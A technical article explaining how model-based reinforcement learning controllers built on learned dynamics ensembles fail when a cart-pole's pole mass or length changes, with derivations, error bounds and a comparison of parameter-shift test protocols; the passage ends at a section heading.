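# Model-based control under changed physics: how learned dynamics ensembles fail and how they can cover unseen masses and lengths

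## What is a controller built on a learned dynamics ensemble?

A controller is a program that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, many times a second. A model-based controller computes those commands with a dynamics model, a function that predicts the machine's next state from its current state and a proposed action. Engineers can derive the model from the laws of mechanics, if they know the machine well enough, or fit it to recordings of the machine in motion. Fitted models are usually neural networks, and engineers often use several at once. An ensemble is a set of dynamics models that one controller uses together, and each model is a member.

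These fitted models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task through trial and a numerical reward. Model-free methods adjust a policy, a direct mapping from states to actions, without modeling the motion. Model-based methods first use their data to fit a model. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) compared eleven model-based algorithms with four model-free ones. It gave the usual reason for fitting a model first, that doing so greatly reduces the number of trials needed, and the usual drawback, that errors in the model severely impair the controller. One such error is inherent in the method, because the recordings come from a single machine with a single set of masses and lengths. If that machine later carries a heavier load or a longer limb, the model still predicts the motion of the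 original machine.

### The cart-pole

The standard small example is the cart-pole. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole attached by an unmotorized hinge, so the controller can keep the pole upright only by moving the cart. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the balance task in Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym software library. The state consists of the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, and the pole's angular velocity θ̇. Each action pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. An episode starts with all four state values within 0.05 of zero and gives a reward of 1 per time step. It ends when the pole leans more than 12°, the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or 500 steps have passed.

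The constants of the system stand in the program code, which Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* reproduces:

| Constant | Symbol | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cart mass | M | 1.0 |
| Pole mass | m | 0.1 |
| Half the pole's length | l | 0.5 |
| Gravity | g | 9.8 |
| Size of the push | – | 10 |
| Time step | – | 0.02 s |

A full episode therefore lasts ten seconds. According to a comment in the code, the default length of 0.5 is half the pole's length, but *Contextualize Me* (2022), which lists the same defaults, labels it as pole length. Researchers also vary the task. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), the action is any force between −1 and 1, and other work starts with the pole hanging down and rewards swinging it up.

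The state includes none of the constants in the table. A cart-pole with a heavy pole and one with a light pole can therefore have the same four state values, receive the same push, and be in different states a moment later.

### The transition function and its learned copy

Let s be the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and ξ the physical parameters, here M, m, l, g and the strength of the push. The transition function f(s′|s,a; ξ) gives the probability of each next state. The simulated cart-pole is deterministic, so a single next state has probability 1. The program computes two accelerations from the state, the force and the constants, using equations given in the next section, and then advances the simulation by 0.02 seconds. On a real cart with a noisy motor, the same state and action could lead to different next states.

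A learned model f̂(s′|s,a; w) approximates this function from recorded transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state. The network weights w replace ξ. If all the transitions were collected under a single setting ξ₀, the nominal physics, the effect of the pole's mass is spread through thousands of weights, and the model has no separate mass parameter that a user could change later.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the ensemble design that much later work starts from, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Training begins with N recorded transitions. For each of the five networks in the ensemble, the program draws N transitions at random from this set, putting each one back before the next draw, which is called bootstrapping. Some transitions therefore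 appear two or three times in a network's data, and when N is large, about 37% are missing from it. As a result, each network trains on a slightly different dataset.

Each network returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every state variable, which together describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over next states. Training adjusts the weights until the recorded next states are as probable as possible under these curves. In practice the program minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one transition, leaving out constants, is

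loss = Σᵢ [ (μᵢ − s′ᵢ)² / σᵢ² + log σᵢ² ],

with i running over the state variables. The fraction penalises a wrong mean, and the penalty is heavier the smaller the stated variance. The logarithm grows with the variance, so a uniformly huge variance does not pay either. Take an error of 0.1 in one variable. A variance of 0.01 gives a loss of about −3.6, an overconfident 0.0001 gives about 91, and an overcautious 1 gives 0.01. The lowest loss lies where the variance equals the squared error. Away from the training data nothing in this formula holds the variance in place. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or explode there, and clamped it to the range that occurred in training.

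The networks predict the change in the state, and the program adds that change to the current state. At 0.5 metres per second the cart moves one centimetre in a time step, so a network that predicted the new position directly would mostly copy its input. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) give this reason for predicting the change, which was already standard practice, in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*.

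Variations of this design are still in use. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) describes a block-pushing controller that uses a three-member bootstrapped ensemble, though each member returns a single prediction without a variance.

### Planning with the model

Suppose the pole leans 3° to the right and the controller has to plan the next half second. With 25 pushes and two choices for each, there are more than 33 million possible sequences, so planners sample from them. Random shooting, as Wang and colleagues describe it, draws action sequences uniformly at random, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted reward and keeps the sequence with the highest total.

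The cross-entropy method uses its samples more efficiently than random shooting. It draws a batch of action sequences, picks the few with the highest predicted reward, moves its sampling distribution towards them, and repeats. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the simulator itself as the model to rule out prediction errors. Both methods had 2,500 samples, which the cross-entropy method drew in five rounds of 500, and it did significantly better. The advantage matters less with a single action variable. On the cart-pole of Wang and colleagues, plain random shooting with a learned model reached the maximum score of 200.

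Whichever search it uses, the controller carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then measures the state and plans again. This is called model predictive control (MPC). Because each plan starts from where the cart and pole actually are, errors in the previous plan's predictions do not carry over. Replanning takes a lot of computation, though, and in the 2019 benchmark neither random shooting nor PETS chose actions fast enough to control the simulated machine in real time.

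### Why one network is not enough

Searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome also selects for errors in the model. Among thousands of candidate plans, some will look good only because the model is wrong in their favour. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) give examples in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*. In a game where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planned ball passed through the top of the cup. In another plan, a humanoid floated in mid-air.

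The errors are worst where data are scarce, and the search moves towards those states. Kurutach and colleagues point out that the usual machine-learning safeguards, such as cross-validation, protect predictions only on states that resemble the training data, whereas policy optimisation "steers the optimization exactly towards areas where data is scarce". If recordings of a cart-pole hardly ever include a pole at 11°, a network may predict that one gentle push rights the pole from that angle. Nothing in the recordings contradicts this, so a planner could deliberately bring the pole to 11°.

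One approach is to fit several networks to the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of training examples, and to pick one at random for each simulated step. The networks make nearly the same predictions where training data is plentiful, but they make different errors where it is sparse, so a plan that relies on one network's mistake does badly under the others.

PETS applies the same idea to planning through trajectory sampling. For each candidate sequence, it starts 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step of the plan, it moves a particle forward by drawing a next state from one ensemble member's bell curve. A particle can keep the same member throughout the plan or switch members at every step. The plan's score is the average reward over all particles. Suppose four members predict that the pole falls after 10 steps and one predicts that it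 stands for all 25. If the particles are divided evenly among the members and each keeps its member throughout, the plan scores 13. A plan that holds the pole up for 20 steps under every member scores higher.

How much an ensemble helps depends on the task. Chua and colleagues ranked their probabilistic ensembles above single networks and above deterministic ensembles, whose members predict no variance, on every task except the cart-pole. Lutter and colleagues confirmed this only in part. When they trained deterministic members on predictions several steps ahead, these did at least as well as the probabilistic ones, and the size of the ensemble made little difference on the cart-pole. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reported a robot-navigation task in which a three-member ensemble predicted more accurately than a single network but planned significantly worse. An ensemble is therefore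 a sensible precaution against exploited errors, but it doesn't guarantee protection, and it is nearly unnecessary on a cart-pole whose physics never change.

### Randomness and ignorance

Two quite different things can make a prediction uncertain. The system itself may be random, as when a motor delivers a slightly different force each time it receives the same command. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. Or the data may be too few to settle what the system does, which is epistemic uncertainty, and which in principle vanishes as recordings accumulate. In PETS each member's variance σ² stands for the randomness. The members' disagreement stands for the lack of data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their common mean, which with B members is

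u(s,a) = (1/B) Σ_b ‖ f̂_b(s,a) − f̄(s,a) ‖².

Chua and colleagues illustrated the idea with points from a noisy sine curve with the middle removed. The ensemble members predicted similar curves and noise levels near the remaining points, but their predictions diverged in the gap.

In practice, σ² and the members' disagreement don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. Lutter and colleagues note that most simulated tasks in this field are deterministic, so there is no randomness for σ² to capture. They attribute its usefulness on these tasks to other effects, including a lower bound on the variance that makes errors harder to exploit. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that trajectory sampling mixes the two uncertainties again during prediction. On a simple random walk, the simulated particles spread much more widely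 than the real process does, because the members' disagreement adds to the noise at every step.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement is not a consistent estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Its theory shows that when networks fit a fixed data set exactly, their spread away from those data comes from the random initial weights, and a training setting controls the scale of that spread. Disagreement is meant to measure missing knowledge, but whether it does so has to be checked case by case.

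An unknown physical parameter counts as missing knowledge under this scheme. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) classifies a change in friction as epistemic because the simulator stays deterministic and a model trained on varying friction could learn to identify it. The same holds for a change in pole mass, so ensemble disagreement should rise when the mass changes, if disagreement works as intended.

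### Training a policy inside the model

A controller can use the model to train a policy beforehand, rather than to plan at every step, and then run the policy alone, which takes one quick network evaluation per action. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known method of this kind, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO uses the same probabilistic ensemble as PETS and fits it to all the real transitions collected so far. It then picks random states from that data and simulates a few steps from each. The current policy chooses the actions, and a randomly drawn ensemble member predicts each next state. Soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, improves the policy on these simulated transitions. The improved policy then collects more transitions on the real system, and the loop repeats.

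Short simulations are the main point of the method. Janner and colleagues start from a guarantee of the form

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − C,

where η[π] is the reward that policy π earns in reality, η̂[π] is the reward it earns in the model, and C is a gap that grows with the model's error and with the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Over a long simulation the errors compound and C swamps any gain. Starting from real states and stopping after a few steps keeps it small. Taken literally, their worst-case formula recommends simulations of zero steps, that is, no use of the model at all. The case for using it rests on a measurement: networks trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly as the policy moved away from that data.

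Both methods became known for learning from little data, in tests where the physics stayed the same. In 2018, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples on the half-cheetah than soft actor-critic and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation, both model-free methods. A Gaussian process, an older type of model, did slightly better than PETS on cart-pole swing-up. A year later, MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. These comparisons are now dated. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a more recent method, derived from MBPO, that learned to race a small unicycle robot from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional MPC controller.

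### Parameter shift and the zero-shot test

Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker (2024) observe in *UDUC* that a controller often has to run on a system other than the one that supplied its data. A robot's mass or damping may change over time, or an engineer may train a controller in a simulator and deploy it on hardware. Parameter shift is the part of this mismatch that lies in the physical parameters. The training data come from f(s′|s,a; ξ₀), the controller runs on f(s′|s,a; ξ) with ξ different from ξ₀, and the task and reward stay the same. For the cart-pole, the pole's mass or length changes, while the track, the four state variables and the reward of one point per upright step stay the same.

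PETS and MBPO address a different problem from parameter shift. As a policy improves, it reaches states that are missing from its data, but the physics haven't changed, so a few more recordings correct the model. Under parameter shift, the correct prediction can change even for a state and action that are well covered by the data, such as a pole 2° off the vertical and a push to the right.

A zero-shot test measures how well a controller handles changed physics. Zhang and colleagues train on one default setting, change a parameter, and run the controller on the changed system without fine-tuning the model or the policy. The controller can still use feedback. An MPC controller measures the state and replans at every step, and a controller may also estimate the new constants from its last few movements, as long as its weights stay fixed.

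## Why does control fail when the test physics differ from the training physics?

Suppose a network has learned the nominal cart-pole perfectly, so for any state and push it predicts exactly what the equations of motion give for a pole mass of 0.1 and a half-length of 0.5. If we then swap in a pole with a different mass or length, every prediction error comes from the swap. Since equations describe both poles, we can calculate the size of each error with algebra.

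### The equations of the cart-pole

Let θ be positive when the pole leans right, and let F be the push on the cart, positive to the right. The simulator computes

θ̈ = [ g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ̇² sin θ)/(M + m) ] / [ l (4/3 − m cos²θ/(M + m)) ]

ẍ = [ F + m l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ) ] / (M + m).

Near the upright position sin θ is almost θ, cos θ is almost 1, and the θ̇² term is negligible. The first equation then shrinks to

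θ̈ = aθ − bF, with a = 3g(M + m) / [l(4M + m)] and b = 3 / [l(4M + m)].

The coefficient a measures how strongly gravity topples the pole, and b measures how strongly a push on the cart counters it. The last column below gives the tilt after half a second for a pole that starts at rest at 1°, if the left and right pushes cancel out.

| Pole | a | b | Tilt after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (m = 0.1, l = 0.5) | 15.8 | 1.46 | 3.7° |
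| l = 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.49 | 1.7° |
| m = 1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 5.7° |
| m = 10 | 46.2 | 0.43 | 15° |

The factor 4/3 applies to a uniform rod that turns about one end, with l as half its length, so the comment in the simulator's code labels it correctly. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the same system as a point mass on a massless stick and convert the masses and the length to match. Their formula also gives 15.8 for the nominal pole.

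Length divides both coefficients, so a pole three times as long moves exactly like the short one, but √3 ≈ 1.7 times slower. Mass hardly changes the fall, since making the pole a hundred times heavier only triples a, which can never exceed 3g/l = 58.8. The main effect of a heavy pole is that the cart can barely influence it, because b keeps shrinking towards zero as the mass grows.

### One biased step

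When a pole at rest leans 0.1 radians (5.7°) to the right and the cart is pushed to the right with 10 N, the angular acceleration for l = 0.5 is 1.58 − 14.63 = −13.1 rad/s², which changes the angular velocity by −0.26 rad/s over one 0.02 s step. For l = 1.5, the acceleration is 0.53 − 4.88 = −4.4 rad/s² and the change is −0.087 rad/s. A network trained on the short pole therefore overstates the change threefold for the long one, even though its training data may cover this state thousands of times. With a pole mass of 10, the network predicts even the wrong sign, because the true change is +0.007 rad/s and the pole falls to the right despite the push.

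Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a small change in the pole's mass makes the next-step prediction inaccurate, which leads to a bad plan and a lower return. Their cart-pole experiments varied the push force and the pole's length rather than its mass. They also had models predict 20 steps ahead from the true actions under unseen physics, and an ordinary model's predictions drifted away from the real motion in the later steps.

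### How the error grows over a plan

A plan feeds every prediction back into the model as the next input, so an early error passes through all the later steps. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the result. Let Δ be the largest one-step error, and let K be the largest factor by which a single step can stretch the distance between two states. After n steps the error is at most

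Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Near upright, small differences grow by about 8% per step along the direction in which the nominal pole falls, so K is about 1.08. Over 25 steps, the sum is 76Δ. It would be 25Δ for a system with K = 1 and about 9Δ for one with K = 0.9, where differences shrink. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that errors can grow roughly like K to the power H over H steps unless the system contracts.

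In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on artificial linear systems whose stability they could set, and on simulated robots including a cart-pole. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the system approached instability, and past that point it became too large to plot. The system's own dynamics affected the error more than anything else they varied, including the design of the network. A pole balanced on a cart is unstable whatever its mass, so it is prone to this rapid error growth.

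These tests used the same physics for training and testing. Changing the physics adds systematic errors. If the model overstates the effect of a push, every push to the right produces an error to the left. These errors largely cancel when a plan alternates between left and right pushes, but they add up when it pushes one way for several steps, as a planner has to do to catch a falling pole.

### From wrong predictions to a wrong action

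A planner only has to rank the candidate plans correctly, so a model's prediction errors matter only if they change which plan is chosen. Lutter and colleagues found that in the ball-in-cup game, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their prediction error was about ten times that of models with a finer step.

With the longer pole, the nominal model misleads the planner only mildly. From the same start, at rest and leaning 5.7°, the nominal model predicts that the quickest way to bring the pole upright and still is to push right for about 0.09 s and then left for about 0.08 s. This plan leaves the long pole leaning 3.9° and almost motionless. The right plan also pushes right and then left but takes 1.7 times as long. The nominal model ranks it low because it would throw the short pole far over to the other side.

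With the heavy pole, control can fail because the nominal model gives the same score to a plan that works and a plan that lets the pole fall. The balancing task gives one point for every step within 12° of upright and nothing extra for standing straight. Suppose a pole starts at rest at 3°. One plan pushes right at once, and another alternates left and right for 0.2 s before pushing right. Under the nominal model, the tilt grows to 4° during the delay, which is still easy to correct, and with suitable pushes afterwards both plans collect all 25 points. With m = 10, only the first plan works. The second lets the tilt reach 6° during the delay, the full 10 N can no longer stop the fall, and the pole passes 12° after about a third of a second.

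### What replanning repairs

For the long pole, replanning from each measured state is nearly enough. If the pole is at 5.2° instead of the predicted 4.5°, for example, the controller plans another push to the right. Every plan is too short, but the controller replaces it before reaching the end.

The interval between plans matters for the same reason. When Lutter and colleagues made their controllers replan less often, the reward sometimes fell, partly because the controllers took more steps before responding to a mismatch. The loss was large on the ball-in-cup and walking tasks for ensembles whose members predict a variance, while deterministic ensembles lost little or nothing. Those tests kept the physics fixed, so they show that frequent correction helps under ordinary model error.

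Replanning doesn't change the model, so the same bias enters every new plan. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call these errors "persistent". In their cart-pole swing-up test, they set the planner's cart and pole masses below the true values because a planner with that bias always pushes too weakly. They also describe the opposite fault, in a robot that pushes an object across a table using a model in which the object stops as soon as the pushing stops. When the object slides instead, the robot keeps over-correcting and can eventually push it off the edge.

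How weak is too weak? Near upright, a planner that penalises effort acts much like a linear feedback rule F = kθ + dθ̇, in which k is the force per radian of tilt and d the force per unit of angular velocity. The model determines both numbers. Putting the rule into θ̈ = aθ − bF gives

θ̈ + bd θ̇ + (bk − a)θ = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The tilt dies away only if both coefficients are positive, so d must be positive and k must exceed a/b, which equals g(M + m). For pole masses of 0.1, 1 and 10, the threshold is 10.8, 19.6 and 108 N/rad. A controller with k = 15 balances the nominal pole but drops the one with m = 1, however often it measures the state, because its response to each tilt is too weak.

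The standard cart-pole partly hides the error in k because its push is fixed at 10 N. A rule that always pushes towards the side where the pole is falling amounts to a very large k near upright, and it passes all three thresholds. Tasks with adjustable force or a penalty on force show the error more clearly.

### Where the pole's length comes back

The threshold g(M + m) doesn't depend on the pole's length l, so in the idealised case, with continuous measurement and unlimited force, a rule that balances one pole balances a pole of any length. Real controllers measure at intervals and hold each force until the next measurement, so whether they can balance a pole does depend on its length.

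With a step of T seconds and the simulator's update rule, the tilt dies away only if bd lies between T(bk − a) and 2/T + T(bk − a)/2. For T = 0.02 s, the upper limit is a little over 100 per second. Since b grows as the pole gets shorter, a rule that suits a long pole can be too forceful for a short one. The rule that steadies the pole with l = 1.5 using the least force has k = 21.6 and d = 9.4. It also works for l = 0.5, where bd is about 14. Below l ≈ 0.07, about a twentieth of the original length, it over-corrects at every step and the swings grow.

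The speed of the fall sets a second limit. Leong and Doyle show that a delay τ between measurement and action amplifies some measurement noise by a factor of at least e^(τ√a) under any controller, even when a person watches the best point on the stick. For the nominal pole, this factor is 1.08 with a delay of 0.02 s. With a delay of 0.3 s, their figure for human reactions, it is 3.3 for the nominal pole, 2.0 for l = 1.5 and more than 40 for l = 0.05. This is why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom. A slow planner also adds to τ, but a simulation that pauses while the planner computes doesn't include this delay.

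### The limit set by the motor

The cart has to accelerate steadily to hold a pole at a constant tilt. Setting θ̈ and θ̇ to zero in the full equation gives tan θ = F/[g(M + m)]. The table shows this tilt for a 10 N push, next to the thresholds for k.

| Pole mass | Smallest k (N/rad) | Largest tilt that 10 N can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 43° |
| 1 | 19.6 | 27° |
| 10 | 108 | 5.3° |

No model can keep the pole from falling once it tilts past the largest angle that full force can hold. For pole masses up to about 3.8, that angle is beyond the 12° at which the episode ends. For heavier poles it is smaller than 12°, so the pole can become unrecoverable while the episode is still running. The track limits recovery further, because a cart holding a tilted pole soon runs out of room.

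A falling pole becomes unrecoverable at a smaller angle than one at rest. Near upright, the fall is unstoppable once θ + θ̇/√a exceeds F/[g(M + m)]. For a pole of mass 10 this limit is 5.3°, so a pole that leans 3° and is falling at 20° per second is already lost, since 3 + 20/6.8 = 5.9. In the balancing task's starting states the sum stays below 3.3°, so the motor is strong enough to catch even this heavy pole at the start, and an oracle controller could do so. A planner with the nominal model would place the limit at 43° and may let the pole drift past 5.3°, where the motor can no longer recover it.

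Leong and Doyle describe the same limit in people. By their measure, a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, unless balancing it takes more strength than the person has.

### The simulation lemma

Can theory say in general how much reward a wrong model costs? The usual answer in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, by which a reward counts less for each step it lies in the future. If V is the total discounted reward of a policy on the real system and V̂ its total in the model, then

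|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T / [2(1 − γ)²].

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward. ε_T is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, summed over all states, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound. The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the common conclusion that the loss from model error grows with the square of this horizon.

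The bound is loose for two reasons. The first is in the proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. Take γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1. The lemma allows a loss of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr count only the probability that the model still has right, which gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/[1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)],

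or 83 in this example. They construct a pair of systems that reach this value exactly, so no better bound exists under the same assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from the way models learn, since tighter analysis has nothing left to offer.

The second reason, which is worse for the cart-pole, is that a comparison of probabilities ignores how far apart two predictions are, as Asadi and colleagues point out. The cart-pole is deterministic, so a model whose predicted angle is off by a millionth of a degree gives the true next state probability zero. ε_T is then 2, its maximum, just as it would be if the model predicted a pole hanging upside down. The lemma allows a loss of 9,900, and the improved bound a loss of 99 out of 100, whether the pole's mass has changed by 1% or a hundredfold.

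Asadi and colleagues therefore measure the distance between states and use it to bound the lost reward. The bound requires a reward that changes gradually with the state and dynamics that at least halve the distance between any two states at every step, but the cart-pole meets neither condition.

Bhardwaj and colleagues extend the lemma to a planner with a limited horizon that uses an estimate of the reward beyond it. In their bound, a longer horizon increases the loss from a wrong model and reduces the loss from a wrong estimate. A short horizon therefore gives some protection against changed physics, but it makes the planner rely more on the estimate, which may itself come from the old physics.

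### Small errors and lost stability

Sharper results exist for linear systems with quadratic costs, a class that includes the upright cart-pole while the tilt is small and the force stays within its limits. A certainty-equivalent controller fits a model and then acts as if the model were exact, as an MPC controller with a single network does. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the model's coefficients are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε². The bound is quadratic because the cost varies smoothly and is lowest at the optimal controller, so small deviations from that controller barely raise it.

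The cart-pole shows both this result and its limit. When small random disturbances strike the pole, the rule that keeps it up with the lowest mean squared force has k = 2g(M + m), twice the stability threshold. For the nominal pole, k = 21.6 and d = 5.4. The table compares the mean squared force of the nominal pole's rule on heavier poles with that of the best rule for each.

| True pole mass | Extra cost of the nominal rule |
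|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 159% |
| 1.2 and above | The pole falls |

When m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the error in the mass doubles and the extra cost roughly quadruples, as the theorem predicts. The cost goes to infinity near m = 1.2, where the total mass is twice what the model assumes, which is the limit of the factor-of-two margin in k. A test at m = 0.3 would hardly reveal this failure.

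Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier robust controller, which allows for model error in its design. The robust controller falls short of optimal by an amount that grows in proportion to ε, so it does worse when the model is nearly right, but its guarantee holds for much larger errors. They conclude that robustness is worthwhile when uncertainty is moderate. If the physics stay fixed, more data can also bring the model error into the range where the certainty-equivalent controller works well, since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. After a parameter shift, more recordings of the old pole don't help in this way, because they bring the model closer to the old pole's dynamics, not the new one's.

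Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove that MPC with a wrong model still brings a real nonlinear system to rest if the model's error is small in proportion to the distance from the target state and the size of the action. Unlike in earlier results, the permitted error doesn't shrink as the planning horizon grows, because the stability of the controlled motion offsets the accumulation of errors. A change of mass or length produces an error of this proportional form, since a motionless upright pole with no push stays still whatever its mass or length. A learned network may have a small error even in that state, in which case the guarantee is only that the pole settles near upright.

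The model error in Moldenhauer and colleagues' example is far smaller than the error from a longer pole, though. Their example is an inverted pendulum whose model differs from the true motion only because it computes each time step with an approximate formula. The mismatch is about 1.5 millionths of the combined size of state and action, and the theorem certifies stability for horizons of 45 steps or more. Tripling the length of the cart-pole's pole changes the next angular velocity by 0.21 rad/s per radian of tilt, which is over a hundred thousand times larger. Moldenhauer and colleagues say that their bounds may be fairly conservative, and the long pole supports this, because simple feedback balances it without difficulty despite an error far larger than any their example certifies.

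## How is a parameter-shift test set up on the cart-pole and similar tasks?

The bounds above are too loose to predict how far a particular controller's score drops when the pole gets heavier or longer, so researchers measure the drop with zero-shot tests in simulation. Every team picks its own constants, ranges and scoring rule, and these choices can determine whether the same controller looks robust or fragile.

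### Which constants change

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates changes in physical constants, such as the mass of an object, from noise in the sensors, the motors or the surroundings. A parameter-shift test varies only the constants.

On the cart-pole, researchers usually vary the pole's length along with its mass, the strength of the push, or both. Varying more constants doesn't always produce different dynamics. The push F, the cart mass M and the pole mass m enter the equations only through the ratios F/(M + m) and m/(M + m), so multiplying all three by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged. Cutting the push to a tenth is therefore the same test as making both the cart and the pole ten times heavier.

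### What the controller trains on

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common protocol with three versions of each task. The default version keeps the cart-pole's standard constants. The random version samples the push force, pole length and pole mass for every episode, uniformly and independently, from ranges around their defaults. The extreme version samples each of them from two intervals, one below and one above the random range. For the pendulum, the default length is 1, the random range is 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme intervals are 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. Packer and colleagues train every algorithm on each version and test it on all three, which gives nine pairings. Only the pairings with default training test a controller that has seen just one set of physical constants.

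Lee and colleagues have no such pairing. They draw the push from eleven values and the length from five, so even their plain dynamics model, which has no mechanism for adapting, trains on up to 55 different cart-poles. Its test scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model trained on only one would perform.

The Real-World RL suite is a set of simulated robots with adjustable constants, delays and sensor faults. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with it in *An Empirical Investigation of the Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a policy on the default robot and then changed each supported constant, and in many cases the policy failed completely. In the second experiment, they varied the pole's length during training, over four ranges that widened from 0.9–1.1 to 0.3–3.0. Some runs drew a new length at random for each episode.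 Others gradually increased the length from episode to episode and then reset it, as when a part wears out and is replaced. Wider ranges slowed learning.

Two later studies train on only one setting. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) tests model-free policies on the Real-World RL suite. In the other study, Zhang and colleagues test model-based controllers on two of the suite's robots and an MPC controller on their own cart-pole.

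### How far the test values go

| Protocol | Training values | Test values | Changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | Default: push 10, length 0.5, mass 0.1. Random: push 5–15, length 0.25–0.75, mass 0.05–0.5 | The random ranges, or the extreme intervals on either side of them | Together | Share of episodes with at least 195 of 200 steps upright |
| Lee and colleagues | Push 5–15, length 0.40–0.60 | Moderate: push 3, 3.5, 16.5 or 17, length 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 or 0.75. Extreme: push 2, 2.5, 17.5 or 18, length 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 or 0.85 | Together | Mean reward, at most 200 |
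| Real-World RL suite, with the ranges of Zhang, Wang and Boedecker | Length 1.0, mass 0.1, almost no damping | Length 0.3–3, mass 0.1–10, joint damping up to 0.2, slider damping up to 3 | One at a time | Robust-AUC, at most 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Length 1.0, mass 0.1 | Length 0.3–3, mass 0.05–10 | One at a time | Robust-AUC, at most 100 |

The ranges differ most for mass. The random version of Packer and colleagues makes the pole at most five times heavier than the default, while both Zhang studies go up to a hundred times. The tests on larger robots are just as uneven:

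| Robot | Constant | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (Packer and colleagues) | Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250, or 500–750 and 1,250–1,500 |
| Half-cheetah (Lee and colleagues) | Factor on all masses | 0.75–1.25 | 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 1.6, or 0.2, 0.3, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Walker (Zhang and colleagues) | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Walker (Zhang and colleagues) | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1–10 |
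| Quadruped (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker) | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–10,000 |
| Humanoid (Zhang and colleagues) | Head size | 0.09 | 0.01–0.19 |

Labels such as "extreme" therefore have no fixed meaning across papers, and they can be wrong within a paper. For a four-legged robot called the ant, Lee and colleagues trained on leg-mass factors of 0.85 to 1.0 and list 0.20 to 0.40 as the moderate test and 0.40 to 0.60 as the extreme one. The moderate range is further from the training range, but their controllers scored lower in the extreme test, so the two listed ranges are probably swapped.

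Packer and colleagues chose their ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. A fall in the score from default to extreme therefore partly reflects this choice of ranges and is not evidence of how fragile policies are in general. Comparing algorithms on the same ranges is still informative.

### Half-length, full length and episode length

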